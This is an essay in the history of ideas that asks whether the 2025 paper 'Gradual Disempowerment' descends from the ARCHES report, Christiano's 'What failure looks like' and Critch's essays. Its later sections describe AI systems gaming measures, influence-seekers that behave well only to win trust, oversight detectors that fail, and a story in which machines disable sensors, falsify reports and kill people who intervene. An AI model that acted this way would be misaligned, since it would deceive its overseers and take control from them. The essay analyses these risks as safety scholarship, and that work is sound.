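# From ARCHES to "Gradual Disempowerment": how far the 2025 paper descends from earlier writing on AI catastrophe without a takeover

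## The texts in question and how influence between them can be tested

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe without any machine seizing power. In this scenario, AI systems take over work, and then decisions, in the economy, culture and government, and people gradually lose their influence over all three because institutions no longer need them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea under that name in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. By then, other researchers had been describing similar catastrophes for nearly six years. Krueger had also co-written one of the earlier texts, a 2020 report known as ARCHES, which suggests that the paper may have grown out of the report. Whether it did, and how far, is a question in the history of ideas, a field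 that has often answered such questions wrongly.

### Five texts in order of date

The oldest of the five texts is *What failure looks like*, an essay that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. It describes a slow loss of control, in which machines pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, and a sudden one, in which influence-seeking systems fail together.

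*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* followed on 11 June 2020. In it, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how each of 29 directions of technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction, including where many people hand tasks to many AI systems. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger at the MILA institute in Montréal.

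Critch then wrote two essays alone. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (November 2020) he rated fields of AI research by how much they would help humanity survive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) he imagined automated companies that trade with one another until they have no use for people. The second title openly plays on Christiano's.

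*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared almost four years later. Its six authors argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that AI could remove that dependence.

Christiano's essay is about fifteen months older than ARCHES, so an idea that appears in both ARCHES and the 2025 paper may have reached the later paper from Christiano without passing through ARCHES. It may not have begun with Christiano either. He wrote in *What failure looks like* that none of its concerns were novel, and he thanked another forum writer, Wei Dai, for sharpening one of its examples. Critch and Krueger likewise expected some of their readers to know a large volume of existing thought on the subject, much of it informally written. Forum comments and conversation leave only a patchy record of how ideas spread, which makes it hard to show that any one text was the source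 of another.

### Terms a reader will need

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half matters here because people could survive in comfort and still lose any say over their future. Critch and Krueger confined ARCHES to extinction because it is relatively concrete and easy to agree about. "Gradual Disempowerment" counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Christiano has also reasoned in terms of potential. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that the failure never happens. He thought that the loss from the worst form of failure would be close to, but not quite, 100%.

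An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still make mistakes or serve an operator whose wishes harm everyone else. Christiano presented both of his stories as the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which leaves open what happens if they succeed. An AI manager that faithfully raises its owner's profits might still help to push people out of the economy.

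A *multipolar failure* is a catastrophe that many interacting actors cause, with none of them in control or solely responsible. The collapse of a fishery is an example, since every boat contributes to it and no captain decides on it. In the more familiar story, by contrast, one AI system, or one group that owns it, gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a text from the effective altruism movement, expresses doubt that a multipolar outcome would do much to stop a single dominant power from emerging afterwards, if such a power is possible at all.

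*Competitive pressure* keeps the actors in such a story from stopping. A firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do more cheaply loses customers to a firm that does not. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes some states that slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Each actor may see the danger and still go on, because whoever stops alone bears all the losses from stopping and prevents very little of the harm. Economists and students of arms races have used this reasoning for generations, so finding it in two texts on AI is poor evidence that one author read the other.

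### Skinner's conditions

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, asked in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969) what a scholar would have to show before saying that writer B took an idea from writer A. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the hunt for influences, restates his conditions as follows:

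- The doctrines of A and B are alike.
- B did not get the doctrine from anyone other than A.
- The likeness is not chance, which means ruling out that B arrived at the doctrine independently.

Hyrkkänen adds the obvious requirement that A came first. Hardly any claim of influence meets all of these requirements, and he concludes that proving intellectual influence is practically impossible.

His worked example has much in common with this case. Eduard Bernstein edited a German socialist newspaper from exile in Switzerland. In 1888 the Swiss government, under German pressure, expelled the paper's editors, who moved to London. That autumn Bernstein began attending lectures at the Fabian Society, whose members wanted to reach socialism through reform rather than revolution. His friend Friedrich Engels began to worry about the company he kept. By the late 1890s Bernstein held much the same views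 as the Fabians, and his allies and opponents agreed that England had changed how he saw the world.

The likeness, the order of events and the personal contact all seem to support the claim that the Fabians influenced Bernstein. Bo Gustafsson argued in a 1969 dissertation that their influence was decisive, but he also showed that many people in the capitalist world of those years held similar ideas before Bernstein did, so he could have found them elsewhere. Herbert Frei, who compared the two bodies of thought in detail in 1979, allowed that Bernstein might have become a reformist without meeting a Fabian. Hyrkkänen finds it more useful to suppose that Bernstein and the Fabians faced the same problems and reached similar answers.

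ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment* also have some similarities, and ARCHES clearly came first. Krueger is an author of both, which is a much stronger personal link than Bernstein's presence in a lecture hall, but it does not settle whether the idea in the later paper came from the earlier one.

The conditions are too strict to use as pass-or-fail tests, because a historian could then never say that a pupil learned something from a teacher if the same lesson also appeared in a book. Skinner later called his early attack on the field philosophically ill-judged, and some historians of political thought have gone back to asking who influenced whom. The conditions are more useful as questions about whether the idea was available elsewhere and whether these authors could have worked it out for themselves, with each answer making influence more or less likely.

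### Merton and the case for independent arrival

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave reasons to take independent discovery seriously. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, distinguished "singletons", which one person discovered, from "multiples", which several people discovered separately. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a later commentary, recounts his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again independently. Merton hypothesized from such cases that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons, not multiples, need special explanation.

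Merton built on the work of William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who had published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries and inventions in 1922. In a follow-up, he observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers, anthropologists, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the phenomenon (Merton 1963). This suggests that the idea of multiple discovery was itself discovered independently more than once.

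If Merton is right, the similarity between two texts can be explained without borrowing, provided their authors faced the same problem with the same tools. It is less clear how well this applies to arguments about AI. Two chemists can find the same gas because it is there to be found, but two essayists who imagine how an economy might slip out of human control have far more room to differ, so agreement in the details of their scenarios is more surprising. On the other hand, anyone who followed AI could see machines taking on more human work, and it is a short step from there to infer that humans would lose bargaining power. Merton's hypothesis also seems hard to refute, because the words "in principle" allow a defender to treat any singleton as a multiple that somebody forestalled.

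### Three explanations and what to expect from each

*Descent* means that the later authors took the idea from the earlier text, directly or through an intermediate source. *Convergence* means that each set of authors reached the idea independently. *Common source* means that both took it from an older source. Different explanations can hold for different parts of the same paper. For example, its general worry might come from a common source and one of its scenarios from the earlier text. One would look for the following traces, with ARCHES as the earlier text and *Gradual Disempowerment* as the later.

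| Kind of evidence | If descent | If convergence | If common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Someone from the earlier text helped to frame the later one from the start | Different people framed each text; any shared author joined after the idea had taken shape | The authors come from one intellectual circle, whether or not any of them wrote both texts |
| Citations | The later authors cite the earlier text where they define terms or build the argument | They omit it, or mention it in a survey of related work | Both sets of authors rely on the same older works at the same points |
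| Distinctive vocabulary | Terms coined in the earlier text reappear, or plain adaptations of them do | Similar ideas appear under unrelated names | The shared terms are older than both texts |
| Authors' testimony | The authors name the earlier text as a starting point | They describe another starting point | They name the same older books, essays or conversations |
| Unconnected parallel work | Little of it appears among people who had not met the earlier text | Several people with no link to the earlier text publish the idea | It appears among people who knew the older source, including some who never read the earlier text |

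A trace counts only as far as one explanation makes it likelier than another does. For a piece of evidence *E*, and for descent against convergence, the rule from probability theory is

$$\frac{P(\text{descent}\mid E)}{P(\text{convergence}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{descent})}{P(\text{convergence})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{descent})}{P(E\mid \text{convergence})}$$

The left side gives the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before. Suppose *E* is that both texts discuss competitive pressure. Almost any text on the subject would, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Now suppose "Gradual Disempowerment" used "prepotence", a word from ARCHES for AI technology whose deployment would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and which humanity could not stop. Independent authors would almost never choose that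 word for that idea, so the odds would rise sharply. Its absence would change the odds much less, because writers often keep an idea and drop an awkward name.

Citations are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed researchers about particular references in papers they had written. In 54% of cases, the cited work had little or no influence on them. Such citations were concentrated among lightly cited works; researchers tended to find highly cited papers earlier in a project, more often through people they knew, and to read them more closely. These are self-reports, and people may misremember or flatter themselves, a problem the team discusses in a section of its *Supplementary information for How status of research papers*. Still, taken as a base rate, the figure means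 that a citation alone is about as likely as not to reflect real use. Its position and purpose in the paper are usually better evidence than its presence.

Even someone a writer knew personally and often named may have had little influence on him. Voltaire knew the English deist Lord Bolingbroke and mentioned him often, and critics long treated Bolingbroke as his master. *Bolingbroke and Voltaire* reports that Voltaire quoted him less accurately than any other English deist, and that hardly any important deist had less direct influence on Voltaire's criticism of religion.

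Skinner was also sceptical of asking authors what influenced them. In a 1966 essay, which Hyrkkänen quotes, he saw no procedure for turning testimony about an intellectual relationship into evidence of the relationship itself. Bernstein, for example, denied that the Fabians had been his model. Scholars who were sure of their influence explained the denial away by saying that he wanted to seem original, or that he would have lost his standing in the German party by admitting English influence. If investigators can dismiss denials this way, no testimony can count against them. A specific statement made near the time, such as which text the writers began from, in which month, and who suggested it, still deserves more weight than a general tribute or denial, because other records can contradict it.

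Krueger's authorship is similarly ambiguous evidence of descent. One shared author out of six would be expected if the paper descended from the earlier work, but also if five people had already worked out the argument and then invited a colleague known to care about the subject. Knowing when he joined and which parts of the argument he shaped would distinguish these histories.

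## The ARCHES report of 2020

ARCHES is more than a hundred pages long, and most of them catalogue technical research, from mathematical proofs about software to privacy for committees. The material a later writer on gradual loss of control could have used is mainly in the opening definitions, two short risk scenarios and the last four research directions.

### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger chose the word *prepotent* so they could discuss unstoppable AI without assuming it was smarter than people at everything. They call AI prepotent if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and people could not halt or reverse the transformation even if everyone alive suddenly agreed to try. Changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

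ARCHES suggests that any of several abilities might be enough. An AI system might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to intervene, or persuade nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. None of these requires *superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal, since it only has to get past the immune system.

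The definition covers more than single machines, because ARCHES uses "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. ARCHES calls this usage "agent-agnostic", a term Critch used in the title of his 2021 essay. A market full of machines could therefore be prepotent even if no machine in it was, and it could become prepotent years after people started using it.

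ARCHES calls a prepotent system *misaligned* if humans cannot survive its effects. Critch and Krueger think this outcome is likely unless people work to prevent it, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complex food, and most possible changes to the planet would remove at least one of these. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would probably kill a human visitor. The comparison is weak for systems that companies build to please customers, because those systems are far from arbitrary. Critch and Krueger partly concede this, since they say the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate how much would be enough.

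Critch's employer, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), was less cautious. It called the existential threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable" in its release notice, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020).

### Who delegates to whom

ARCHES treats the use of AI as delegation and sorts cases by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. An organisation counts as a single human if it is united enough to act as one. The examples here are everyday ones, not the authors' own:

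- **Single/single:** one person asks one digital assistant to book a dentist's appointment.
- **Single/multi:** a warehouse owner runs a fleet of robots that fetch goods.
- **Multi/single:** a family shares one smart thermostat and disagrees about the temperature.
- **Multi/multi:** thousands of commuters ride in self-driving cars from competing manufacturers, and the cars all meet at the same junctions.

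Most technical research on AI safety before 2020 concerned single/single delegation, and Critch and Krueger thought that focusing exclusively on it could mislead. If a laboratory builds a powerful system that does what the laboratory wants, outsiders will seek a share of control, and the builders may disagree about how to use it. The laboratory can make money by selling copies, and rivals have reason to reproduce the system's capabilities. ARCHES therefore predicts that a single/single case soon tends to become a multi/multi one, and calls this the *multiplicity thesis*.

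ARCHES then asks whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance. On the optimistic view, people who have good single/single systems will find ordinary political ways to coordinate their use. Governments agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a body with no formal hierarchy manages the basic protocols of the internet. The pessimistic view has precedents too. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading programs interacted and prices collapsed. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had tactics to suit them. ARCHES also imagines that, ten years on, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

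Critch and Krueger do not choose between these views, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world is unstable enough to need the answers. The precedents support this modest conclusion. They give much less support to a fear of gradual disempowerment, because the crash and the war were both sudden and neither made people unnecessary to the economy. They do show that tools can serve their separate owners and still do damage together, but this supports only part of the 2025 argument.

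### Two tiers of risk

ARCHES divides its risk scenarios by how close they are to extinction. Tier 1 covers AI deployments that humanity cannot survive, and Tier 2 covers social conditions that make such deployments more likely.

| Type | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Uncoordinated development | No single team is mainly responsible for the fatal technology |
| 1b | Unrecognised prepotence | The developers do not realise that the technology is, or will become, unstoppable |
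| 1c | Unrecognised misalignment | The developers do not realise that it is, or will become, unsurvivable |
| 1d | Involuntary deployment | It gets into use against the developers' wishes, for example through an accident or a theft |
| 1e | Voluntary deployment | The developers release it knowingly, from indifference, malice or confusion |
| 2a | Unsafe development races | Rival teams neglect safety in order to win |
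| 2b | Economic displacement of humans | AI systems push most people out of the economy |
| 2c | Human enfeeblement | People grow physically or mentally weaker as AI systems help or interfere with them |
| 2d | Impaired discussion | Alarmism, party politics, secrecy or an air of science fiction keeps people from assessing the risk |

Unlike Tier 2, Tier 1 is meant to be exhaustive, since each of its types is one outcome of a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers. Because of this two-tier arrangement, ARCHES presents the loss of people's place in the economy as a cause of catastrophe and never as a catastrophe in itself.

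Uncoordinated development is the Tier 1 type closest to later writing on multipolar failure. Critch and Krueger imagine one group deploying a powerful system that lacks a key ability and another publishing an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns from the algorithm and becomes prepotent, though neither group built a prepotent system. They compare this to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons despite the combined danger, and worry that "AI pollution" might accumulate in the same way.

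### Economic displacement

Type 2b takes up roughly a page, beginning on page 30. Critch and Krueger describe a future in which most people have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". They get there in these steps:

1. AI systems gradually replace human workers, until non-human entities carry out most trade and consumption. Many people would find this bleak, the authors say, but it does not yet threaten human survival.
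2. Autonomous corporations outcompete and replace all human institutions. The people who first deploy them may be idealists who want to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient.
3. Some autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling or forestry and supply the others with raw materials.
4. Some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without any humans. Humanity then has no trade leverage over what they do.
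5. The machine economy as a whole may now be prepotent. If so, its waste or its use of resources is hazardous to humans by default.

People might still survive if the leading corporations agreed to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection, even though humans no longer produced anything the corporations valued. ARCHES sees little reason to expect this, because nobody would have been responsible for launching the machine economy as a whole, and so nobody would have coordinated its safety. It classes the outcome as uncoordinated development and proposes finding coordination mechanisms that keep humans, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant.

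In this scenario, the side effects of business kill people, though no machine intends to. Economists call such harms to people outside a transaction externalities. The outline of a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Critch about ARCHES includes the heading "Existential risk is most likely to obtain through externalities", so the idea was more important to him than one page of the report might suggest.

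The move from lost leverage to prepotence is the weakest step. Technology is prepotent only if humanity could not stop it even by acting unanimously, and people with nothing to sell could still have courts, police and armies. A government could tax the autonomous corporations or close their mines. If machines have already replaced every human institution, as step 2 supposes, no such government is left. But in that case most of the loss of control happened before trade leverage became relevant, and ARCHES does not explain how it happened.

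Other parts of ARCHES offer a partial explanation. In Direction 16, a proposal for AI systems that report to human managers in a hierarchy, Critch and Krueger imagine AI systems that make huge numbers of profitable business deals. If nobody has developed a way for these systems to report intelligibly on what they do, governments and firms must either insist on more human involvement and give up some of the profit, or allow more autonomy and risk losing control in the long run. Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger note that switching a system off may be politically impossible once a society depends on it for something like food distribution. Together these passages describe how a state could keep its legal powers and still fail to use them, although ARCHES never connects the passages to the displacement scenario.

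### Enfeeblement

The discussion of Type 2c is shorter, and both types are covered on pages 30 to 32. Critch and Krueger reason that if machines do most or all human labour, people may become weaker in body and mind. Individuals and institutions may then make worse decisions and mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from more capable generations. That would raise the chance of disasters unrelated to AI, and of every Tier 1 type except voluntary deployment. Critch and Krueger propose that societies track agreed measures of attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory, social skills and physical health to detect a general decline.

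The evidence for this chain is thin. ARCHES cites studies of smartphones, gaming and children's sleep, but notes that most work in the area is observational, which makes it hard to base policy on. Teenagers losing sleep because of their phones is also a poor model for surgeons forgetting how to operate because machines always do it.

Enfeebled people can no longer do the work, whereas displaced people may be as capable as ever but too slow or expensive to hire. The 2025 argument about lost bargaining power does not depend on people becoming less able, so it is closer to displacement (Type 2b). In practice, displacement and enfeeblement might reinforce each other, since people who never do a job have little reason to keep up the skills for it.

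Both risks come up again later in the report. Critch and Krueger warn that research on cooperation between machines could produce "runaway economies of AI systems" that work well together and leave people out. In Direction 17 they prefer hierarchies with a human at every level to those with humans only at the top, partly because the first kind would preserve more jobs and perhaps valuable skills.

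### How progress on one system is supposed to help with many

Critch and Krueger expect discoveries about single/single delegation to improve understanding of the single/multi and multi/single cases, and those in turn to improve understanding of multi/multi delegation. Within each case, they expect research on *comprehension* (knowing what a system will do) to help with *instruction* (telling it what to do), and both to help with *control* (stopping or overriding it when comprehension and instruction fail). In this scheme, work on aligning one AI system with one person is "the first and simplest prerequisite" for the rest.

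The main qualification in ARCHES is that knowledge and products can have opposite effects. A breakthrough in single/single delegation adds to what researchers know, but companies can also use it to release many AI systems, each serving a different customer. These systems then interact in ways nobody designed for. The same breakthrough may make rival developers more willing to deploy, and may lead customers to depend on AI until they lose their own abilities. Societies usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but they cannot if it causes extinction. ARCHES concludes that people may need to understand multi/multi delegation soon after any powerful single/single solution arrives.

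This may be the most useful idea in ARCHES for someone writing about gradual disempowerment, because it explains how success at alignment could make matters worse. But it doesn't show how large the danger is, and it would give no reason to object to research on single systems if research on many systems advanced as quickly.

### Directions 26 to 29

The last four research directions are the report's agenda for many humans and many AI systems.

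**Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria,** is research into what resources a group would need to build a prepotent system. Regulators could use the findings to decide who must register and submit to audits, just as American farm rules apply only above certain levels of production or fuel storage. Critch and Krueger suggest that researchers start with games, by measuring how processing speed and memory translate into victories. Later they want a theory that predicts, without a contest, which of two systems would dominate the other. Such a theory might even support a treaty against AI that would make one human population "relatively prepotent" over another.

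Direction 27, social contract learning, concerns AI systems that respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions coexist. The test case is a self-driving car, which must protect its passengers well enough to retain customers, treat other road users fairly and avoid creating traffic jams.

**Direction 28, reimplementation security**, aims to stop people from altering an AI system in ways that make it dangerous. ARCHES proposes disguising code so that others can use it without understanding it, and monitoring access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer the disguised code.

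Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria, addresses displacement most directly. Critch and Krueger look for economic and social roles in which nobody gains much by replacing a person with a machine. Their first example is Alice, a small-business owner whose blog competes for a place in Google's search results. She pays a specialist firm to arrange the page. When she falls behind her competitors, she lets the firm choose her headlines too. She makes each of these decisions herself, but eventually the firm writes every post in her name and she is no longer a blogger.

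The authors make this precise with the *program equilibrium*, an idea from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs play a game on their behalf. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' payoffs, programs $P$ and $Q$ are in equilibrium when

$$u_1(P,Q)\ge u_1(P',Q)\quad\text{and}\quad u_2(P,Q)\ge u_2(P,Q')$$

for every alternative program $P'$ and $Q'$. In other words, neither player would want to replace her program after seeing the other's. Now let $H$ be a real person and $P$ a program that models how she decides. The triple $(H,P,Q)$ is a human-compatible equilibrium if $P$ and $Q$ are in equilibrium, and $P$'s behaviour against $Q$ predicts $H$'s very well. The AI system $Q$ would then have a stable relationship with the person, to the extent that everyone trusts the model of her.

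Such an equilibrium might not exist because the person is too slow, decides badly, or cannot prove what she is thinking. A computer can produce a record of its internal states, and programs that read each other's code can sometimes cooperate where ordinary players could not. In 2019 Critch had proved a theorem about programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma once they find a proof that the other will do the same. Machines might therefore shut even honest people out of an economy built on such proofs. This is a second way machines could displace people, separate from the cost of labour.

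It is unclear whether the mathematics could achieve the goal of Direction 29. If a machine does a job better, faster and more cheaply, the employer gains by replacing the worker, and an exact definition of equilibrium will not remove that gain. ARCHES gives only one sure example, a game that pays a player only for proving that she is human. A society could create jobs on that principle by requiring human judges or witnesses, but its institutions would have to be willing to keep the rule when dropping it became profitable.

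Nearly all the work proposed in these four directions is mathematical or computational. Institutions appear as users of the results, with regulators applying a threshold, states signing a treaty, and committees supervising a system. This emphasis suits the intended readers, AI researchers. For Type 2d, the risk of impaired discussion, Critch and Krueger say that they have no technical research to offer and that social science might help.

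### Where the scenarios came from

Critch and Krueger cite seven earlier works when they discuss unemployment through automation, including Bill Joy's essay "Why the future doesn't need us", Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which occupations computers could take over. So the first step of their displacement scenario came from a well-known public debate, and any later author could have drawn on that debate without reading ARCHES.

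The steps about autonomous corporations and trade leverage have no such support. For the claim that a machine economy might be prepotent, ARCHES cites only Alan Turing's "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", of about 1951. In the quoted passage, Turing predicts that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, share ideas with one another and take control, but he does not mention trade. The economic version may be original to ARCHES or may come from conversations. If it appears in later work, it is therefore a better sign of descent than talk of lost jobs.

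ARCHES does not cite Christiano's *What failure looks like*. A dislike of informal writing probably doesn't explain the omission, because Critch and Krueger cite several blog and forum posts, including a 2017 post by Christiano on how to break problems into parts. Their reference list also includes two technical papers he co-wrote. They were still collecting references after his essay appeared in March 2019, since they record consulting one web page as late as 30 July 2019. They consulted another in December 2017, so some of the work on ARCHES came before the essay, though the dates don't show whether the displacement scenario did.

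In the acknowledgements, the lead author thanks 18 people, including Christiano, for conversations about existential risk from AI that each lasted at least three hours. Ideas could therefore have passed between the two in either direction without being cited. The acknowledgements don't include the dates or specific subjects of the conversations, so they show little more than that the two were in contact.

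### What ARCHES lacks

Critch and Krueger never tell a full story of decline. The displacement scenario is a chain of possibilities with no dates, no named companies and no account of what people see or do while it unfolds. The example of Alice's blog follows the pattern of such a decline, since each sensible step leaves her with less to do, but it concerns one person's small role and ends before anything serious happens.

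ARCHES says almost nothing about culture. In its remarks on side effects, it suggests that people who consult machines more than one another may come to trust one another less, and that beliefs may become less accurate if machines settle plans without people having to resolve their disagreements. It does not discuss who would write the songs, news and arguments in such a world, or what values those works would spread.

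ARCHES also assumes that governments act for the public. States appear as regulators, partners in oversight and occasionally as reckless competitors. Direction 27 applies the idea of a social contract, taken from political philosophy, to how machines should behave. But ARCHES does not address why rulers keep their side of such a contract, or whether they would do so if they no longer needed their citizens' taxes, work or military service.

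## Christiano's account of a slow-rolling catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described one way a society could lose control while its institutions still seemed to work. ARCHES, which came later, does not explain how this could happen. Christiano tells a slow story and a sudden one, and they depend on different faults in the AI systems.

### You get what you measure

Christiano distinguishes goals that trial and error can reach from goals that require understanding. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep using the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to improve attempts to persuade Bob much more than attempts to help him decide.

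Crime statistics show how this could go wrong. Suppose a city wants less crime but can count only the crimes that people report, so it gives an AI system the job of lowering that count. At first the system sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, and the city gets safer. But the count also falls if victims stop reporting. Donald Hobson, commenting under *What failure looks like*, imagined such a system making the crime report form longer. Officials would notice, shorten the form and perhaps add a survey on how safe people feel. The system would then look for ways to raise the survey score too. Each repair removes only the tricks that officials can recognise. In Christiano's version, the police end up hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating citizens into feeling secure.

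Hobson thought people would do well in this contest, because the system would be caught many times before it found a method nobody noticed. He expected the result to be no worse than modern capitalism, but he was considering systems only a little better than those of 2019. Christiano also expected repairs to work for a while. He worried about what happens once choosing a better measure becomes too hard for people and they hand that job to machines trained on yet another measure.

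He expects the same thing to happen elsewhere. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money have advisers who convince them, falsely, that they are succeeding. Laws seem to solve problems because lawmakers and voters can no longer see the problems clearly.

In Christiano's account, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and the forces taking control from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Educated observers can reasonably disagree about whether the machines' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many other people sense a problem and vote for reform, but the reforms are badly aimed. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at repair.

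Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make this worse, since human organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure. Christiano replied that current machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and repeating what works, but conceded that AI in general need not have this bias. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which might solve the problem by default. The slow story therefore depends on whether AI improves at hitting targets faster than it improves people's ability to choose them. Christiano gave an argument about training methods but no measurements.

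### Influence-seeking patterns

In the sudden story, developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible *policies*, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. Some policies may aim at gaining influence. An influence-seeking system has good reason to score well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that perform well and alter or discard those that don't. Developers therefore cannot tell from the score whether a system shares their goal or is pursuing it only to gain influence.

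Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He was pessimistic because many different goals would lead a system to seek it, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system in small steps, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough to exploit the test.

Influence-seeking is a different fault from chasing a bad measure. A system that suppresses crime reports is doing what its training rewarded, and a better measure would improve its behaviour. An influence-seeking system behaves well only while that is to its advantage, so a better measure may teach it to look trustworthy. Christiano admits that the two faults can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a police system that resists being switched off may be trying to protect its crime figures or to preserve itself.

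People could try to detect influence-seekers, but detection works only if the detector understands more than its target does. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than humans, people have to automate the detectors, which may then start to seek influence too.

At first the influence-seekers provide useful services and give sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly; an automated company, for example, might take its investors' money and run. If people are good at containing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting. Meanwhile they come to depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together. At that point, the influence-seekers have less to gain by cooperating. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a few failures, which spread to other systems. The survivors are left with powerful influence-seekers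 that they cannot remove.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in such a collapse, so they might police one another. Wei Dai replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power around the same time without much coordination. Ngo accepted that influence-seekers as powerful as countries could easily cause a catastrophe, but doubted that systems only as powerful as companies could. When he later reread the essay, he found it too vague about what the failing systems do and gave the scenario less credence.

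Christiano also describes a bloodless version. As armies, police forces and government offices become automated, their leaders keep their titles but depend on machinery they do not understand. Eventually a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government panics and tries to respond, but it has to rely on the same machinery.

### How slow is the slow story?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who later gave feedback on the 2025 paper, complained in the comments that the essay misled readers into thinking that no robot army would ever seize control. Christiano largely agreed. He said the slow story was misleading in one respect, because it described the last period in which people could still change the outcome, which might be brief. He expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it would be too late to act once robots were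 killing people. He also told Shulman that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In a later clarification, which another commenter quotes under *What failure looks like*, Christiano goes further and treats catastrophic cases of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the damage becomes permanent. On AXRP in 2021, he described how it might become permanent. Once people have made a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they cannot undo the change, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world do not want them to. By "people" he presumably means mostly machines.

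Christiano's 2019 essay describes a decline, but he expected machines with the wrong goals to end it by force or by refusing to obey, so reading the essay as an account of a long, peaceful decline goes beyond his view.

### The second story

Christiano returned to the subject in April 2021 with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" refers to a fault in what training rewards. The machines in the story learn the rewarded goal faithfully, but it is the wrong goal. He deliberately made society more competent than he expected it to be, alignment somewhat harder, and the outcome worse. The events run as follows:

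1. Machine learning takes over factories, shipping, construction and investment, and an enormous boom begins. The American government's main concern is that the boom should go at least as fast at home as in China.
2. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment plan, so they judge results. Customers like the products, account balances rise, and cities survive simulated wars.
3. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted messages report that all is well.
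4. Developers penalise any trick that people discover later, and they add more cameras, satellites and audits of auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that will ever look bad.
5. When criminals use drones to steal and kidnap, new rules make attacks traceable and people become safe again. They are healthier and happier by every measure they have, but they understand neither the rules nor their own army.
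6. AI watchdogs stop being useful. Some always find a danger that they cannot explain to humans, and others never find one.
7. The system for detecting problems finally breaks down without leaving a trace in any report. Machines disable the sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

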